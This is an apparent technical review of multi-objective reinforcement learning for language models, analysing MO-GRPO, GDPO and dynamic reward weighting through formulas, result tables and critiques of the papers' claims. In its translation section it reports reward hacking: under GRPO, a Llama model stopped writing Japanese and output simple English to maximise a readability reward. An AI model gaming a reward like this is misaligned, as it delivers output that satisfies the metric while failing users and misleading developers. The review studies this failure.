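GRPO normally adds the rewards first and then normalises the total. The division by the standard deviation shrinks or stretches everything in the group alike, so it can't correct an imbalance between the rewards. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how closely the advantage *A* follows each reward in a large group:

$$\text{Corr}(r_k,A)=\frac{\sigma_k^2+\sum_{j\ne k}\text{Cov}(r_k,r_j)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma}$$

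Here σ<sub>k</sub> is the standard deviation of reward *k* and σ is that of the total. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to σ<sub>k</sub>/σ.

One of their tasks is to translate English into easy Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Within each type of text, the standard deviation is roughly 0.2 for the readability scores and 0.07 for the accuracy scores. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, the advantage has a correlation of 0.94 with readability and only 0.33 with accuracy, although both have the same weight.

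MO-GRPO (multi-objective GRPO) normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{r_{i,k}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Both correlations are then 0.71. Multiplying a reward by 10 or adding a constant to it no longer changes anything.

MO-GRPO ranks the answers within a group by a weighted sum in which each reward's weight is one divided by its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe it as using hypervolume contributions as its reward, but it has no reference point and never computes a hypervolume.

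Separate normalisation does not help balanced answers. In a group with scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), both rewards have the same spread, so the balanced answer still comes last.

Separate normalisation gives rewards equal influence on the advantage when there are two of them, or any number of uncorrelated ones, but not always when three or more are correlated. Suppose two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and −0.5 with the third. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.81 with each of the first two and exactly 0 with the third, because the third reward's negative correlations with the other two cancel its own contribution. *DVAO*, which sets the weights from each reward's variance within the group, criticises methods that add separate advantages because they ignore such correlations.

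### Translations that weren't in Japanese

The table gives results for two 3-billion-parameter models on the Japanese task. Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini compared the translations with the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
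| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Untrained | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

With GRPO, Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. One simple English sentence scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. The same happened in Chinese, where the share of Llama's outputs in another language rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

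Correcting the reward worked almost as well as changing the algorithm. When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for text in the wrong language, GRPO's win rate on the Chinese task rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Most of the original gap therefore came from the reward's failure to penalise text in the wrong language.

With Qwen, MO-GRPO won 88.8% of the comparisons even though both of its training scores barely changed, so the judge's choices must have depended on something that neither reward measures. Human ratings might have explained this result, but the evaluation was entirely automatic.

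Normalising within each group may not be essential either. Ichihara and colleagues also measured the mean and standard deviation of each reward once, before training, and used those values throughout. This prevented the cheating too, and did only slightly worse than normalising within each group. But the spreads differ between news, fiction and social media, so values measured on one kind of text may not suit another.

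In a simpler test, the policy chose among 50 options with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO found good options faster than GRPO. However, the same option was best for all three rewards, so the test shows how well the methods resist noise, not how well they handle trade-offs.

In a test on following instructions, the two rewards conflict because the reward model tends to give long answers higher scores, while the other reward is for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying close to the original model as the right outcome here, but training achieved very little, because two normalised rewards largely cancel when they oppose each other.

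### What adding first throws away

*GDPO* addresses a different problem, which is that GRPO can give the same advantages to groups with different total rewards. Suppose a group has two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first answer gets neither reward and the second gets one, the totals are 0 and 1; if the second gets both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases (dividing by *n* − 1 in the standard deviation), although the second answer did better in the latter.

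GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) uses the same sum of normalised rewards as MO-GRPO. This gives advantages of ±0.71 in the first group, because one reward is tied, and ±1.41 in the second. GDPO then divides the sums by their standard deviation over the whole batch of questions, which keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards. Training sometimes failed without this step.

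With two answers and two rewards, separate normalisation lets the policy learn only when one answer dominates the other. If each answer is better on one reward, the normalised scores cancel exactly, even when one difference is much larger than the other. In larger groups, the size of the differences does matter.

One example in the paper is wrong. Three answers have rewards of (1, 1, 0) on the first objective and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so each has a total of 1, and GDPO supposedly gives them non-zero advantages. But each answer's second reward is 1 minus its first, so its two normalised rewards add up to zero. GDPO would need unequal weights to tell these answers apart.

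### GDPO on tools, maths and code

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. These are averages over five runs:

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

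Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes totals of 0 and 2 count for more than totals of 0 and 1, as the researchers wanted, but the model never learned the format. The ranges of the rewards may explain this. When four answers are equally correct and differ only in format, ordinary GRPO scales that small difference up to a standard size. Without the division, it stays small compared with differences in correctness, which can be six times as large. On a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

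The maths experiment gave one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
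| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GRPO and GDPO both made the answers much shorter and lost some accuracy, though GDPO lost less. GDPO had fewer length violations than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It was more accurate in ten of them, less accurate in four and equal in one. The abstract's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is therefore true for length but not for accuracy.

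The formula helps to explain why length improved so reliably. If eight of the 16 answers in a group are correct and 15 are within the length limit, a plain sum deducts one point for a wrong answer and one for an overlong answer. Separate normalisation raises these deductions to 1.9 and 4.0. The deduction for length is larger because the length reward hardly varies in this group. GDPO thus penalises rare failures heavily, even on a goal the model almost always meets, which a developer who cares more about correctness might not want.

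Weights are supposed to express such priorities, and in GDPO they multiply the normalised rewards. But reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. A wrong answer then scores 0, a correct but long one scores 1, and a correct and short one scores 2. This reward is a weighted sum with a product inside it, equal to correctness multiplied by (1 + shortness). It is much like the reward for the software adviser, which also gave no credit for fast failures. With this reward, GDPO raised the same model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, the best result for this model and above the untrained model's 55.4%, while 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit. GRPO reached 53.3%, with 29.2% of answers over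 the limit.

On programming problems with three rewards, GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, within 0.7 points on all four benchmarks. GDPO's programs crashed less often on each of them, and fewer of its answers were too long.

### A multiplier that cancels

Lu and colleagues, in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, change the reward as training proceeds. In their hypervolume-guided version, the developer sets the weights *w<sub>k</sub>*. After every training step, the program tests the model on validation questions and calculates Δ*H*, the amount by which its average scores enlarge the hypervolume of the best results so far. The reward for the next step is

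$$\tilde r_i=c\sum_k w_k r_{i,k},\qquad c=0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta H)$$

The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large values, so *c* lies between 0.5 and 2.

Although the method is called weight adaptation, the relative weights never change. If accuracy counted twice as much as brevity before, it still does. The factor *c* only makes all rewards in a step larger or smaller, and GRPO removes it. Write *R<sub>i</sub>* for the weighted sum before multiplication. Both the mean and the standard deviation scale with *c*, so

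$$\frac{cR_i-\text{mean}(cR)}{\text{std}(cR)}=\frac{c\,(R_i-\text{mean}(R))}{c\;\text{std}(R)}=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

(The small constant that programs add to the denominator makes a negligible difference unless the rewards are almost equal.) With standard GRPO, the method should therefore train exactly as fixed weights do.

It is unclear whether Lu and colleagues used standard GRPO, because their appendix names the training library, verl, and lists settings such as the learning rate and group size, but not the normalisation. According to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page, developers switch off the division by the standard deviation to get Dr. GRPO, so ordinary GRPO includes it. The page also recommends putting the drift penalty in the loss instead of the reward. In the loss, the penalty wouldn't interfere with the cancellation.

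The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on maths problems. Each cell gives accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the best checkpoints of a run. The clarity reward checks for signs of explicit steps, such as the words "first" and "second".

| Algorithm and priority | Fixed weights | Hypervolume-guided |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 |
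| GRPO, balanced | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 |
| GRPO, efficiency | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 |
| REINFORCE, accuracy | 0.789 / 837 / 0.977 | 0.805 / 827 / 0.988 |
| REINFORCE, balanced | 0.798 / 872 / 0.994 | 0.788 / 837 / 0.978 |
| REINFORCE, efficiency | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 | 0.790 / 618 / 1.000 |
| RLOO, accuracy | 0.827 / 677 / 0.965 | 0.829 / 813 / 0.940 |
| RLOO, balanced | 0.820 / 720 / 0.940 | 0.823 / 639 / 0.955 |
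| RLOO, efficiency | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 | 0.843 / 700 / 0.980 |

If the division was on, the two GRPO columns come from the same algorithm run twice, and the differences between them, up to 1.8 points of accuracy and 82 tokens, are due to chance. The hypervolume version did better on six of the nine GRPO measures and on 13 of the 18 measures for the other two algorithms. I doubt the gains for those two algorithms too, because they are only slightly more consistent than the gains for GRPO, where the method should have no effect.

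REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient, and RLOO uses the average reward of the other answers as its baseline. Neither has to divide by the standard deviation, so *c* can remain in the update and act roughly as a step size. That step size would usually be small. If the hypervolume is measured from zero on rewards between 0 and 1, all the gains in a run add up to at most 1. A factor of 1 requires a gain of 0.35, so after the start the factor could reach 1 at most twice, and it would be near 0.5 most of the time. The comparison lacks the obvious control, which is fixed weights with a lower learning rate.

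Another problem with the REINFORCE figures is that Lu and colleagues ran each set-up three times and reported the fastest run, because runs with identical settings converged at very different speeds. They did this for both methods, so it doesn't obviously favour either, but it hides the variation readers need to judge differences of one or two points.

The method didn't save training time either. The average number of steps needed to reach the best checkpoints fell from 66.5 to 64.0 with GRPO, but rose from 63.8 to 65.5 with REINFORCE and from 61.1 to 62.5 with RLOO. Lu and colleagues call this a marginal gain in efficiency, but the average across the three algorithms rose by 0.2 steps, and the only improvement was with GRPO, where the factor should cancel.

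### Weights that follow the gradients

The second version really does change the weights. At each step, the program computes a gradient *g<sub>k</sub>* for each reward and an influence score, the dot product of that gradient with the sum of all the gradients:

$$I_k=g_k\cdot\sum_j g_j,\qquad w_k\leftarrow\frac{w_k\,e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\eta I_j/\mu}}$$

Here η is the learning rate and μ controls how quickly the weights change. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large or if improving it also improves the others. Changing the weights alters the balance between the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation doesn't cancel the effect.

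The rule shifts weight towards the objectives whose gradients would most raise the unweighted total of all objectives in the next step, so it can make a conflict worse. In the earlier MGDA example, the content gradient was (3, −1) and the style gradient was (−1, 1). Their sum is (2, 0), so the influence scores are 6 for content and −2 for style. With η/μ = 0.1, weights that start equal become 0.69 for content and 0.31 for style. Content then rises faster than under equal weights, but style falls at a rate of 2.1 instead of 1. MGDA would have given style a weight of 0.7 and improved both.

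The rewards in the maths experiment conflicted less. Training for accuracy alone and training for clarity alone changed the model in similar ways, while brevity pulled in a different direction but was quick to learn. The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and the weight on accuracy kept growing. The table uses the same three measures as before:

| Weights | GRPO | REINFORCE | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
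| Fixed, accuracy | 0.836 / 831 / 0.948 | 0.764 / 1375 / 0.830 | 0.815 / 1100 / 0.905 |
| Fixed, balanced | 0.830 / 861 / 0.960 | 0.760 / 1336 / 0.850 | 0.820 / 847 / 0.937 |
| Fixed, efficiency | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.755 / 1361 / 0.825 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 |
| Gradient-based | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.802 / 1202 / 0.868 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 |

With GRPO, the gradient-based version matches the best accuracy of the fixed weights and uses 22% fewer tokens than the run that achieved it. However, this is not a clear win, because GRPO with fixed weights and a priority on efficiency achieved practically the same result in the previous table (0.837 / 650 / 0.970).

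The fixed-weight runs probably differ so much between the two tables because the training settings differ. For the gradient-based version, Lu and colleagues let the learning rate decay and practically switched off clipping, the limit on how far one update can move the policy. These settings suit the new method, but the fixed-weight runs seem to have done worse under them. Tuned fixed weights might therefore match the gradient-based version, as they matched the specialised optimisers in multi-task learning.

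The gradient-based version needed 8.9 fewer steps to reach its best checkpoints with GRPO, 1.3 fewer with REINFORCE and 8.2 fewer with RLOO. But it may not have saved time, because a run took 24 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 14 hours for the hypervolume-guided version.

Lu and colleagues also tested PAMA, which is based on the same principle as MGDA. With GRPO, it reached only 36% accuracy, and its answers averaged 1,936 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048. The original code wasn't public, so Lu and colleagues had to write their own version, and the poor result may reflect a failed run more than a weakness of the method.

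Lu and colleagues present changing weights as a way to reach trade-offs that fixed weights miss on a front that curves inwards. Their convergence condition limits this benefit because it requires the sizes of the weight updates to have a finite sum. With bounded gradients, the weights therefore converge, and training then maximises an ordinary weighted sum. On two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell whenever answers became shorter, and changing the weights helped little.

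For tasks such as writing text with citations, *DRBO* instead moves weight towards the metrics that are currently weakest. In the example above, this would protect style if it had the lower score.

### Would this work for a small steering policy?

All three main papers train the language model that writes the answers, rather than a separate small policy that steers a frozen language model. Ichihara and colleagues train theirs through LoRA matrices in their translation experiments. The closest case to a steering policy is *APE* (2026), which trains a prompt enhancer, a model that rewrites prompts for generating and editing images. *APE* switches from GRPO to GDPO when there are several rewards, for instance when a vision-language model checks an image against a list of points.

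A developer could apply separate normalisation to RLPrompt or an adviser without changing the policy. The main risk is that it may amplify noise if the prompt has almost no influence on one of the rewards, which is perhaps true of sentiment in MORL-Prompt's style-transfer task.

Suppose the sampled prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 for content and 0.005 for sentiment, and the frozen model's randomness adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each average score. In a plain sum, noise accounts for 7% of the variance. After separate normalisation it accounts for 49%, because normalisation scales the sentiment reward, which is nearly all noise, to the same size as the content reward. Averaging each prompt's scores over more outputs would help, as would setting a minimum for the standard deviation in the denominator.

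Like MGDA, using gradients to change the weights would add little computation for a small policy but would depend on noisy gradients. Lu and colleagues calculated the influence scores from only the middle layers of Qwen3-8B to save computation, but a developer training RLPrompt's network could use the whole network.
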